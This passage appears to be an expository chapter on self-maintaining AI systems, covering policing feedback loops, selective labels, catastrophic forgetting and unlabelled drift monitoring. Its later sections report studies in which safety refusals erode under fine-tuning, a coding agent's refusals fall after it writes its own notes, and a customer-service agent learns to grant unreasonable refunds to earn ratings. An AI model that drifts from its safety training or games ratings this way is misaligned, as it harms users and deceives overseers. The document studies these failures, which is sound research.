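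Each ball added to the urn changes the districts' shares less than the one before, so the split eventually settles. Ensign and colleagues show that the final split is random, with probabilities that depend only on the starting records. If North starts with three records and South with two, North ends up with more than 80% of patrols in 18% of such towns, and South ends up with most of them in 31%. If the car chose a district at random each day, the records would show that the two had equal crime rates.

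Even a slight difference between the districts eventually sends every patrol to one of them. Suppose a patrol finds an offence 10% of the time in North and 11% of the time in South. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give South 52%, but Ensign and colleagues prove that South eventually gets all of them in the urn model. Whatever the current split, South's share of new records is slightly larger than its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps growing.

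How quickly patrols shift to South depends on how long the system keeps its records. If it keeps them all and each district starts with 50, South reaches two-thirds of the patrols when the two districts have about 150,000 records in total, ignoring chance. If the system instead retrains every month on only that month's records, the ratio of South's patrols to North's grows by 10% a month, and South's share of patrols rises from half to 72% after ten months and 91% after two years.

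Retraining only on recent records is risky even when two districts have equal crime. If they produce 100 records a month between them, initially split 60:40, random variation would leave one district with no records, and therefore no patrols, after about 11 years on average.

### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data by discarding a larger share of the records from places that get more patrols. Suppose North gets 900 of 1,000 patrols and South gets 100, and one patrol in ten finds an offence. The police record 90 offences in North and ten in South. Dropping 90% of North's records and 10% of South's leaves nine from each, so the model learns that the districts have the same offence rate. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

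The researchers tested this with estimates of drug use in the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents. Allocating patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent 56.7% of officers to the first district, but the uncorrected urn model eventually sent all of them there. Counting residents' reports equally with incidents found on patrol reduced the error but did not remove it. The researchers also ran PredPol's algorithm through 300 simulated years. The split of officers between the districts varied widely from run to run without the correction and fluctuated around the right value with it.

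The correction changes only the model's input data, so an unattended system could apply it without an engineer. But the system must distinguish patrol records from other records, and it has nothing to reweight in a district that gets no patrols. The correction also assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might not work otherwise.

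### Oakland and Los Angeles

The Oakland data came from an earlier study, Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), which examined how far police records differ from actual crime. They built an artificial population that matched Oakland's demographics and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Drug use appeared fairly evenly spread, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas, as elsewhere.

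Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged areas that already had too many records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across groups.

This disparity came directly from the old records, without any feedback. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which police found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted and other areas then grew larger than in the first simulation.

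No police force acted on these predictions, and critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the study used drug crime because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, also cites emails in which a PredPol lobbyist told San Francisco police that the company predicted drug crime.

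A field trial in Los Angeles produced a more reassuring result. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. The boxes were chosen either by a human analyst or by an algorithm that used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. A random draw each day decided which, and the officers were not told.

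Black people made up 41% of the Black, Latino and white people arrested, both on days when the algorithm chose the boxes and on days when it did not, and the racial mix did not differ significantly (p = 0.70). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, for example from 102 to 208 in the Southwest division. But those boxes also had more reported crime, and arrests per reported crime were unchanged in two divisions and lower in the third.

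The two studies are compatible because they used different data and made different comparisons. Police mostly learn of drug crime by looking for it, but victims report most burglaries and car thefts whether or not a patrol is nearby. Lum and Isaac compared the algorithm with an outside estimate of drug use, while the Los Angeles trial compared it with human analysts, who could have had the same biases. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests themselves were biased, and that "pessimism may be warranted" if a model used arrests or offences that police have discretion to pursue.

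The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop, because the maps alternated from day to day and any records that the algorithm's patrols added could also influence the analysts' later choices. Brantingham and colleagues disclose that two of them co-founded PredPol and serve as directors.

### Evidence from systems in use

The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined predictions that PredPol made for real police forces. The fewer white residents an area had, the more likely the software was to predict a crime there. This disparity could come from a feedback loop, initially skewed crime records, or real differences in crime, and the predictions alone cannot show which.

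The direction of the bias also varies by city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore and found feedback with both PredPol and simpler maps of crime hot spots. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster. When the simulation used all crime records, patrols concentrated mostly in white neighbourhoods.

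Avon and Somerset Police in Britain built at least 23 predictive models, according to *Predictive Policing*, a German blog post about an investigation by Liberty Investigates and WIRED. Outside auditors found that a burglary model had been less than 10% accurate over three years, and they could not find the source code or the list of variables. The post attributes the failures mainly to poor data and does not identify a feedback loop, so the case is evidence that unreliable predictions stayed in use, but not that patrols reinforced them.

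### Outcomes known only for the people stopped

The selective labels problem arises when a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of a judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The court learns whether the defendant would come back only if the judge releases him.

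Suppose the metro system stops 100 passengers in a day, and fingerprints show that 60 of them are on the watchlist. Its records show that 60% of its stops were right, but not how many wanted people it missed. The records would be the same whether it missed ten and caught 86% of the wanted people, or missed 400 and caught 13%.

The US Border Patrol has a similar gap in its data. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a programme in which AI scans licence-plate data and flags vehicles with "suspicious" driving patterns for police to stop. Police learn what is in the cars they search, but nothing about the cars that drove on.

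Human decisions add another difficulty because a judge may act on something that never enters the record, such as a defendant's manner in court. Two defendants with the same file can then have different risks, so the outcome of the one who was released is a poor guide to what the jailed one would have done. A fully automated gate avoids this problem if the system stores everything the gate used to decide. But to recover the missing outcomes exactly, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also requires every kind of case to have some chance of selection. A gate with a fixed threshold fails this condition because it never stops anyone who scores below the threshold.

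Random checks would show roughly how many wanted people the system misses. Checking 1,000 of the metro's 200,000 daily passengers at random would find about 60 wanted people in a month if the system were missing 400 a day, but only one or two if it were missing ten. This would require about 30,000 stops a month, nearly all of innocent people, and a fingerprint check that stayed reliable.

### When retraining settles

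A prediction can also change the outcome itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky charges him more interest, which makes him more likely to default. They studied what happens when a developer repeatedly retrains a model on data that its previous version helped produce.

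Retraining settles on a single model if ε < γ/β. ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the training error rises as the model moves away from its best fit, and β limits how fast the slope of that error can change as the data or the model changes. Each retraining multiplies the distance between the current model and the final one by at most εβ/γ. For a model that predicts one number and minimises the squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, which means that raising the prediction by ten must change the outcome by less than ten.

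Suppose police record 20 offences a month in a district from residents' calls, plus one more for every two the model predicts, because higher predictions bring more patrols. If the model starts by predicting 100, police record 70. The retrained model then predicts 70, police record 55, and the figures keep falling towards 40. At 40 the prediction matches the records, so retraining changes nothing and no alarm goes off, even though the true number of offences could still be 100.

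Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. It has the lowest error on the data it produces, but another model might have an even lower error on the data its own predictions would produce. Suppose an event's probability is 60% plus a fifth of the predicted probability. A prediction of 75% is stable, because the event then happens 75% of the time. A prediction of 83% has a slightly lower average squared error, because it raises the event's probability to 77% and so makes the outcome less uncertain.

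Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model is close to the best one if the data respond only weakly to the model, but it can be much worse if they respond more strongly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where the convergence condition holds but retraining settles on the model with the highest error of all.

Some systems never settle on a stable model. If a burglary forecast brings patrols that deter every burglar, the next model is trained on data with no burglaries and predicts none. The patrols stop, the burglars return, and the cycle repeats. The guarantee that retraining will converge also requires a training error with a single, well-defined minimum, which neural networks generally lack. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the assumptions fails.

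The two equal districts also fail the condition. When all records come from patrols, each additional percentage point of patrol share adds one percentage point to the share of records, so ε is exactly 1. Any split of patrols between the districts therefore produces the same split in the records, which appears to confirm the original allocation.

### What complaints, witnesses and courts add

Residents' complaints weaken this loop because they do not depend on where the patrols went. Suppose North gets 90% of patrols, crime is equal, and the system retrains each month on that month's records. If half of the records are complaints that reflect the true rates, North's share falls to 70%, then 60%, then 55%. If only a tenth are complaints, North's share is still 61% after a year. With no complaints, it stays at 90% apart from random swings. Ensign and colleagues found that when crime rates differ,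 complaints reduce the error but do not eliminate it.

Complaints are incomplete even in a democracy. Isaac cites research on US crime surveys that found victims reported 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes to the police. Another study he cites estimated that Milwaukee's minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police beat Frank Jude. People who fear a regime would probably report even less, and fear and censorship can mislead its ruler in other ways.

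Witnesses can identify a suspect whom the model scored as harmless, which supplies some of the labels that are missing when police use the model's scores to choose whom to investigate. Courts correct wrongful arrests instead, because they review only people whom police have already arrested. Suppose police arrest 100 people the model flagged, 60 of them are guilty, and a court acquits the other 40. Those acquittals can become training data, but a system that treats every arrest as proof of guilt would record 100 correct predictions.

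Complaints also help least with offences that have no victim to report them, such as private meetings of dissidents, which a repressive government may care about more than burglary. Political policing therefore resembles the drug enforcement in Oakland more than the theft patrols in Los Angeles, since most of its records would come from places the state was already watching.

A regime could replace some of this information with machines. Drones could patrol at random, and cameras in every district would come closer to a network of seismographs. But software would still have to decide which scenes counted as offences. If the model that directed the patrols also made that decision, it would record any offence it did not recognise as an ordinary scene, however many cameras had filmed it.

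## Forgetting old abilities during repeated retraining

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. Unlike model collapse, it can occur even when the new data is real and accurate, because learning one thing disturbs what the model had learned about another.

Forgetting happens because a neural network uses the same adjustable numbers, called weights, for many different tasks. Suppose a tiny network scores an image by multiplying its visible-light reading by one weight and its infrared reading by another, then adding the results. A city's old cameras have no infrared sensor, so their images have readings of 1 and 0. The right score for these images is 1, and training has set the weights to 1 and 0. The city then installs cameras whose images have readings of 1 and 1 and should score 3.

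Training on the new images alone raises both weights by the same amount, to 2 and 1, because both contribute equally to the error. Images from the new cameras now get the right score, but those from the old cameras, which half the stations still use, score 2 instead of 1. Weights of 1 and 2 would have given the right score for both types of camera, but the training data had no images from the old cameras, so the error did not show up during training.

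McCloskey and Cohen brought the problem to researchers' attention in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiment. They trained a network on the 17 sums that add one to a digit, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right, and then on the 17 sums that add two. Its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by round 15, whereas people usually forget gradually.

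Forgetting is usually measured as the drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, averaged over all of them. If a face matcher reaches 95% on bare faces and scores 80% on them after training on faces with scarves, its accuracy on that task has dropped 15 percentage points. Another measure is how quickly the network relearns the old task. Some networks that fail every old case relearn quickly, so they had kept part of the ability, but relearning still requires the old examples.

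### Replaying, protecting and adding

Xie and Hu divide the remedies into replay, penalties on changing important weights, and added capacity.

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. In the camera example, training on both kinds of image would lead to the weights 1 and 2. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) reports that forgetting does not occur when all the old data is available. But the archive grows with the number of tasks, so most systems replay only a sample. *MSSR* (2026) describes replay as the most practical remedy for large language models, because the alternatives require either modules that complicate deployment or reliable estimates of how important each of billions of weights is.

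Replay also needs an archive that someone has judged correct. Otherwise every round of training teaches the system the archive's mistakes again, whether a clerk or the system itself made them. Someone must also remove examples whose right answer has changed.

The best-known weight penalty is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues developed at DeepMind. When a network that has learned task A moves on to task B, the training program minimises

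L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, and aᵢ is its value after task A. Fᵢ estimates how much task A depends on that weight, and λ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. Each weight acts as if a spring held it near its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

In the camera example, the old images do not use the infrared weight, so that weight has an F of 0, while the visible-light weight has an F of 1. The penalty holds the visible-light weight at 1, the infrared weight rises to 2, and the model scores images from both cameras correctly. An equal penalty on both weights, with λ = 2, would give weights of 1.5 and 0.5. The old images would then score 1.5 instead of 1, and the new ones 2 instead of 3.

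Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a sequence of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. With no penalty for changing its weights, the network forgot the earlier tasks. With an equal penalty on changing every weight, it remembered more of the first task but could not learn the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned new tasks and still remembered the old ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in a paper with the same title. They also found much less forgetting with this method, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

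The program needs the old examples only once, to estimate F, so it doesn't have to keep a growing archive of them. But the penalty keeps the network close to its old behaviour, including its mistakes. Over many updates, more weights become important to some earlier task, which leaves fewer free to change for new ones.

A system can avoid the conflict between old and new tasks by freezing its original weights and adding new ones for new tasks. *CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) leaves a language model's weights unchanged and trains small adjustments to its internal signals. Similar tasks share an adjustment, and each task also has a private one that later tasks cannot overwrite. The system must store these extra parts and choose the right one for each input. An error in the frozen weights stays until someone retrains them or a later part compensates for it, much like the correction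 cascades described earlier.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new tasks while still remembering old ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, measured it with ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. They paired its 1,000 categories to make a long series of equally difficult tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. After training the network on each pair, they tested it on new photographs of that pair only, so forgetting earlier pairs could not affect the result.

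The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs, and some did worse. The decline appeared across many network designs and training settings.

A simulated four-legged robot lost its ability to walk even though its environment never changed. Under a standard method, its performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every time, and most units in its neural network had become inactive.

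Dohare and colleagues prevented this by resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at each step. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases. An unattended system could use both methods if its designers built them in. The researchers did not test large language models, because a systematic study would require too many training runs, each costing millions of dollars.

### Retraining from scratch

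The usual way to avoid both problems is to discard the old network and train a new one on all the old and new data. Dohare and colleagues compared this with continual updating on images in 100 categories, adding five categories at a time. The updated network kept training on the old categories, so the comparison again isolated plasticity. At first, the updated network did better than a freshly trained one because its earlier learning helped. After 40 categories it began to fall behind, and by 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

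Retraining from scratch takes much more computation than continual updating. If the metro collects one batch of images a month, continual updating processes 120 batches in ten years, while retraining from scratch each month on everything collected so far processes 1 + 2 + … + 120 = 7,260, about 60 times as many. A government could reduce the computation by retraining from scratch once a year and updating in between.

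A model retrained from scratch has only the abilities it can learn from the archived data. Suppose engineers once trained the gate model never to lock in the ruler's guards, then deleted the training examples. A model trained from scratch would lack this exception, while an updated model would start with it but might lose it gradually.

### Skills that last and instructions that fade

Large models forget skills less readily than the early networks did. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained large robot-control models on one task after another by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, and found less than 2% forgetting. Adding methods to prevent forgetting often made the results worse. French also found that in small networks, prior training on random samples from a highly regular subject eliminated catastrophic forgetting. New examples then resembled what the network already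 knew, so learning them required little change.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reviews earlier language-model studies and concludes that pretraining reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found forgetting in models of every size tested as they learned successive sets of instructions.

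A model's training on what to refuse appears more fragile than its skills. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on programming, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. None of this material was meant to weaken the models' safety training. Before and after, they gave each model 240 harmful requests and counted how many it fulfilled.

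On average, Mistral's share rose from 52.1% to 68.7% and Llama's from 5.8% to 33.5%. Every order made both models less safe, but Llama's final share ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across orders. Scores on the earlier tasks fell by only about two points on average, so a team that tracked only skills would have noticed little.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, trained Llama-2-7B on medical, legal and programming data in turn. Its safety score, which combines refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6, while its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 46.1 to 44.8. Elastic weight consolidation raised the final safety score only to 52.1.

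*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes one explanation, which is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. The model learns to begin with a refusal, and the rest of the answer follows from that. Later training that changes how answers begin can therefore undo much of the safety training without affecting what the model knows.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two ways of preserving refusals. The first replayed 500 examples with prepared answers, some refusing harmful requests and some helping with harmless ones. The second used the same examples but trained the model to match the original model's output probabilities. They also counted refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The averages below cover three of the six orders.

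| Training | Mistral: harmful requests fulfilled | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests fulfilled | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Prepared answers replayed | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Original model's outputs copied | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
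| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Copying the original model preserved its faults, so Mistral still fulfilled nearly half of the harmful requests. Prepared answers made it fulfill far fewer of them but also made it refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests. Scores on the three new tasks were similar under every method, so they did not reflect these refusals.

The *SafeAnchor* method restricts training to changes that should not affect refusals and tests the model on 200 harmful requests after training on each subject. If refusals fall too far, it replays safety examples. This kept the safety score at 85.2, or 93% of the original. The process runs automatically, but it relies on a stored set of safety examples and on another model to judge the answers.

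### When agents change themselves

People chose the training data in those experiments, but Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied systems that learn from their own activity. In one method, a model invents programming tasks and trains on its attempts to solve them. Safety fell in every model they tested, even when the self-made data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual when they tracked it over 200 training steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

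A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, began refusing fewer requests to write harmful code without any retraining. Over three rounds of SWE-bench Verified, it wrote down strategies that had helped and consulted these notes on later tasks. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references rather than rules raised the rate only to 66.9%. Freezing a model's weights is therefore not enough to preserve its refusals if it can still add to its own memory.

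An agent can also lose safe behavior suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings, and its safety had collapsed by round 60.

Self-training can also weaken ordinary instruction-following. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained for a long time on their own consistent answers learned to ignore the question and give a fixed response. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists forgotten abilities and weakened safety among the established failures of self-evolving systems.

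### Obedience as something a model can forget

A ruler who relies on machines needs them to refuse orders from everyone else. Suppose engineers train patrol drones to reject any order that does not come from the palace, and the drones later retrain themselves to fly at night. If this trained behavior fades as refusals did in these experiments, the drones may fly better at night but also obey a rebellious colonel. Routine flight tests would not reveal the change.

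The comparison is limited because refusing a harmful request is not the same as loyalty, and most of these models were far smaller than the strongest now in use. A ruler could also put part of the rule in ordinary code, for example by having the drones accept only orders with a valid digital signature. Retraining a model does not change that code, although an automated repair might. Code cannot easily settle cases that need judgement, such as whether an officer with a valid signature is using his unit against the palace.

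In Forethought's scenario, AI systems deliberately build loyalty into each new generation, so they could replay loyalty examples after every update. The experiments suggest this could work, but the examples would need to be kept current. If the ruler dismissed his interior minister, replaying old examples would be dangerous, because it would keep restoring the drones' obedience to the minister until someone removed those examples. Anyone able to edit the stored examples could change whom the drones obey.

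## Detecting decay when no one supplies the right answers

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounding 97 people. A Patriot air-defence battery protecting the area fired no missiles. It had been running for more than 100 hours, during which a rounding error in its clock had grown without setting off an alarm.

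In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for the US Congress, explained what had happened. After the radar detected an object, the software predicted where a Scud would be a moment later and processed signals only from that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The clock counted time in tenths of a second, and the software converted the count to seconds using 24 binary digits. A tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form, so each tenth came out about 95 billionths of a second short. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, and the error was 0.34 seconds.

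| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the last shift would be about 575 metres. The system loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50%, which takes about 20 hours, and the last shift is far beyond that limit at either speed.

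Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, but US commanders had not because they feared that the recorders would shut the system down. On 11 February the US Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Army officials could have calculated the 20-hour limit by simple proportion, but they did not because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the battery would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

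Automated maintenance might have delivered the correction faster, since arranging transport caused the delay. But the Army learned of the fault only because someone had recorded how the system performed in use.

### Visible and invisible changes

The Patriot's error grew at a steady rate, so anyone who knew about it could predict when the battery would fail. Drift in a trained model is less regular, and some kinds can't be detected from the data the model receives.

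*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry publications and distinguished several kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as more images of scarves in winter. Software can measure it by comparing this month's images with last month's. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between an input and its correct answer.

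Suppose a metro model flags passengers who often travel to the harbour late at night as likely smugglers. After some police raids, the smugglers switch to morning trains, and night-shift workers take their place on the late ones. The number of passengers on each train and the travel patterns in the data stay the same, so the model flags as many people as before, but they are now night-shift workers instead of smugglers.

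A third kind, label drift, is a change in how common each answer is. After a prison escape, for example, more of the passengers might be on the watchlist. These kinds of drift often occur together, which makes it harder to tell from the inputs how accuracy has changed.

### Why unlabelled data is not enough

Suppose a detector flags every passenger with a large bag as a smuggler. Its designers tested it on 1,000 passengers whose true status they knew. Of the 100 smugglers, 90 had large bags, and so did 90 of the 900 innocent passengers. The detector missed 10 smugglers and wrongly flagged 90 innocent passengers, so its accuracy was 90%.

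A year later, the cameras count 260 large bags per 1,000 passengers instead of 180. Here are three possible explanations:

| What changed | Smugglers per 1,000 | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More smugglers travel, and both groups carry large bags as often as before | 200 | 100 | 90% |
| More people with large bags travel, and half of them are still smugglers | 139 | 139 | 86% |
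| A holiday begins, and 80 more innocent passengers carry luggage | 100 | 180 | 82% |

The cameras record 260 large bags in every case. More footage would make that count more precise but would not show which explanation is true.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that this problem is general. Even with perfect knowledge of the old data, including its labels, and of the new inputs, one can work out the accuracy of any given model on the new inputs only if some further assumption settles how the correct answers depend on them. Suppose two different sets of correct answers both fit what is known. A model that matches the first set is perfect if that set is true and makes mistakes if the second is. The evidence is identical in both cases, so any method that estimates accuracy from it will be wrong in at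 least one.

So no method works for every kind of change. Garg and colleagues show that a method that gives the right accuracy under the first explanation in the table must be wrong under the second, and vice versa. Their example uses bell curves instead of bags.

The calculation can be easy, however, with the right assumption. A maintainer who knows that only the number of smugglers has changed can find their share of passengers, *q*, by solving 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.26. This gives a *q* of 20%, and accuracy is still 90%. A maintainer who knows that a holiday has begun would choose a different calculation. Software could look up holidays in a calendar, but someone would have to anticipate every event that matters.

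### Comparing inputs

The most common way to detect drift is to compare recent inputs with older ones. One popular measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of last month's images and 45% of this month's were darker than a certain level, the statistic is at least 0.15.

This method detects a decline in accuracy only if the inputs also change visibly, so it would miss the smugglers who changed trains. It can also raise alarms about harmless changes, especially in large systems. With 200,000 images from each of two days, a gap of 0.0043 is statistically significant at the 5% level, so a cloudy morning could set off the alarm. A system that retrained after every such alarm would retrain constantly, and each retraining would bring the risks of forgetting and self-labelling.

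### Using the model's confidence

Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer. Average thresholded confidence, a method developed by Garg and colleagues, uses these scores to estimate accuracy on new data without labels. Suppose a face matcher is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled pairs of photographs. The method finds the score that 900 of the pairs exceed, say 0.7. If 82% of next month's unlabelled pairs score above 0.7, it estimates the new accuracy at 82%. The 900 pairs above the threshold need not be the ones the matcher got right, because only the totals have to match.

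In tests on image and text datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The changes in the data included blurred or otherwise corrupted images, newly collected test sets and unfamiliar subgroups.

The method relies on the model's confidence falling when its accuracy falls. If the smugglers switched trains but the model's inputs stayed the same, its scores would stay the same, and so would its estimated accuracy. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that no method, including theirs, can work for every kind of change. The threshold is also specific to one version of the model, so a system that retrains every month needs labelled data each time to set a new one.

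### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to compare the answers of several models trained for the same task. They tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree more on unfamiliar ones, so rising disagreement can be a sign of trouble. This works only if the models do not make the same mistakes.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor called D3M that is built on this principle. Training many separate networks would take a lot of computation, so D3M uses one network whose last layer has a range of plausible weights instead of fixed ones, and draws many slightly different versions of the model from that range.

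Before deployment, the monitor takes a batch of inputs like those in the training data, measures how often each version disagrees with the main model, and records the highest rate. It repeats this with other batches to build a list of normal values. After deployment, it finds the highest rate for each new, unlabelled batch and raises an alarm if that rate exceeds 90% of the values on the list. By design, about one batch in ten will cause a false alarm when nothing has changed. The monitor does not need to keep the training data, which is useful when that data is private.

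Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with seven other methods on three datasets where the model was known to do worse on the new data. The table shows how often each method correctly raised an alarm.

| New data | D3M, 10 cases | Best other method, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Best other method, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 24% | 69% | 98% |
| A newly collected set of everyday images | 40% | 37% | 74% | 83% |
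| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 97% | 99% | 96% |

No method was best throughout, and D3M's results varied widely between runs. With 20 heart patients, it detected the decline 25% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across ten runs. The researchers also needed to tune its settings carefully, because one setting can make the monitor detect every decline by always raising an alarm.

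The researchers also tested D3M on hospital records, with a model that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. The model had learned from records up to 2018. Its accuracy hardly changed in later years, and D3M raised few false alarms. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, accuracy clearly fell, and every method detected the drop.

D3M's mathematical guarantee applies to an idealised version with only two possible answers. It also assumes that the correct answer for each input has not changed, which rules out the smuggler example. Even when this assumption holds, accuracy can fall without the highest rate of disagreement rising, and an alarm is then about as unlikely as when nothing is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues recommend clear rules for human intervention, such as having hospital staff review the alarms.

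### How real models age

How much these blind spots matter depends on how models decline in practice. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. They trained each model on one year of data and measured its error at different ages, repeating this from many starting dates. They left out datasets with sudden jumps and models that were poor from the start.

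Vela and colleagues found that quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset they tested. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a year or so and then failed abruptly without any particular change in the data. On one weather dataset, a neural network broke down after a year while a simpler linear model stayed accurate. The researchers conclude that data drift alone cannot explain a failure or show when to retrain.

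In some cases the typical error stayed low while the worst errors grew, so an average would have hidden the decline. The 91% figure comes from forecasting models that nobody retrained, so it does not carry over to face matchers or to systems that update themselves. But some of the models failed abruptly, so a model that has been stable for a year may fail without warning. Vela and colleagues add that regular retraining requires constant access to recent ground truth.

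### What organisations do now

In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 52% of the academic studies and 36% of the industry publications described monitoring methods that need no ground truth. But only about 13% of all 136 publications included a test in an industrial setting, and more than half relied on laboratory experiments, simulations or mathematical analysis.

Interviews with people who run such systems show how much the systems still depend on human judgement. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven group discussions with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Six of the seven groups watched the distribution of their models' predictions for signs of trouble. One team expected about 5% of its cases to be positive and would treat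 a jump to 20% as a clear warning. The jump alone would not show whether the model was at fault or the population had changed, the same ambiguity as with the 260 bags.

In five of the seven groups, teams relied informally on colleagues to spot wrong results. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said. Another described a data filter that had wrongly excluded a quarter of the records for months before anyone noticed. A third had spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting in the source data. The sample is small, but it includes an organisation with an established monitoring platform. A self-maintaining system would have the same measurements but no colleagues to report wrong results.

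### The price of asking people

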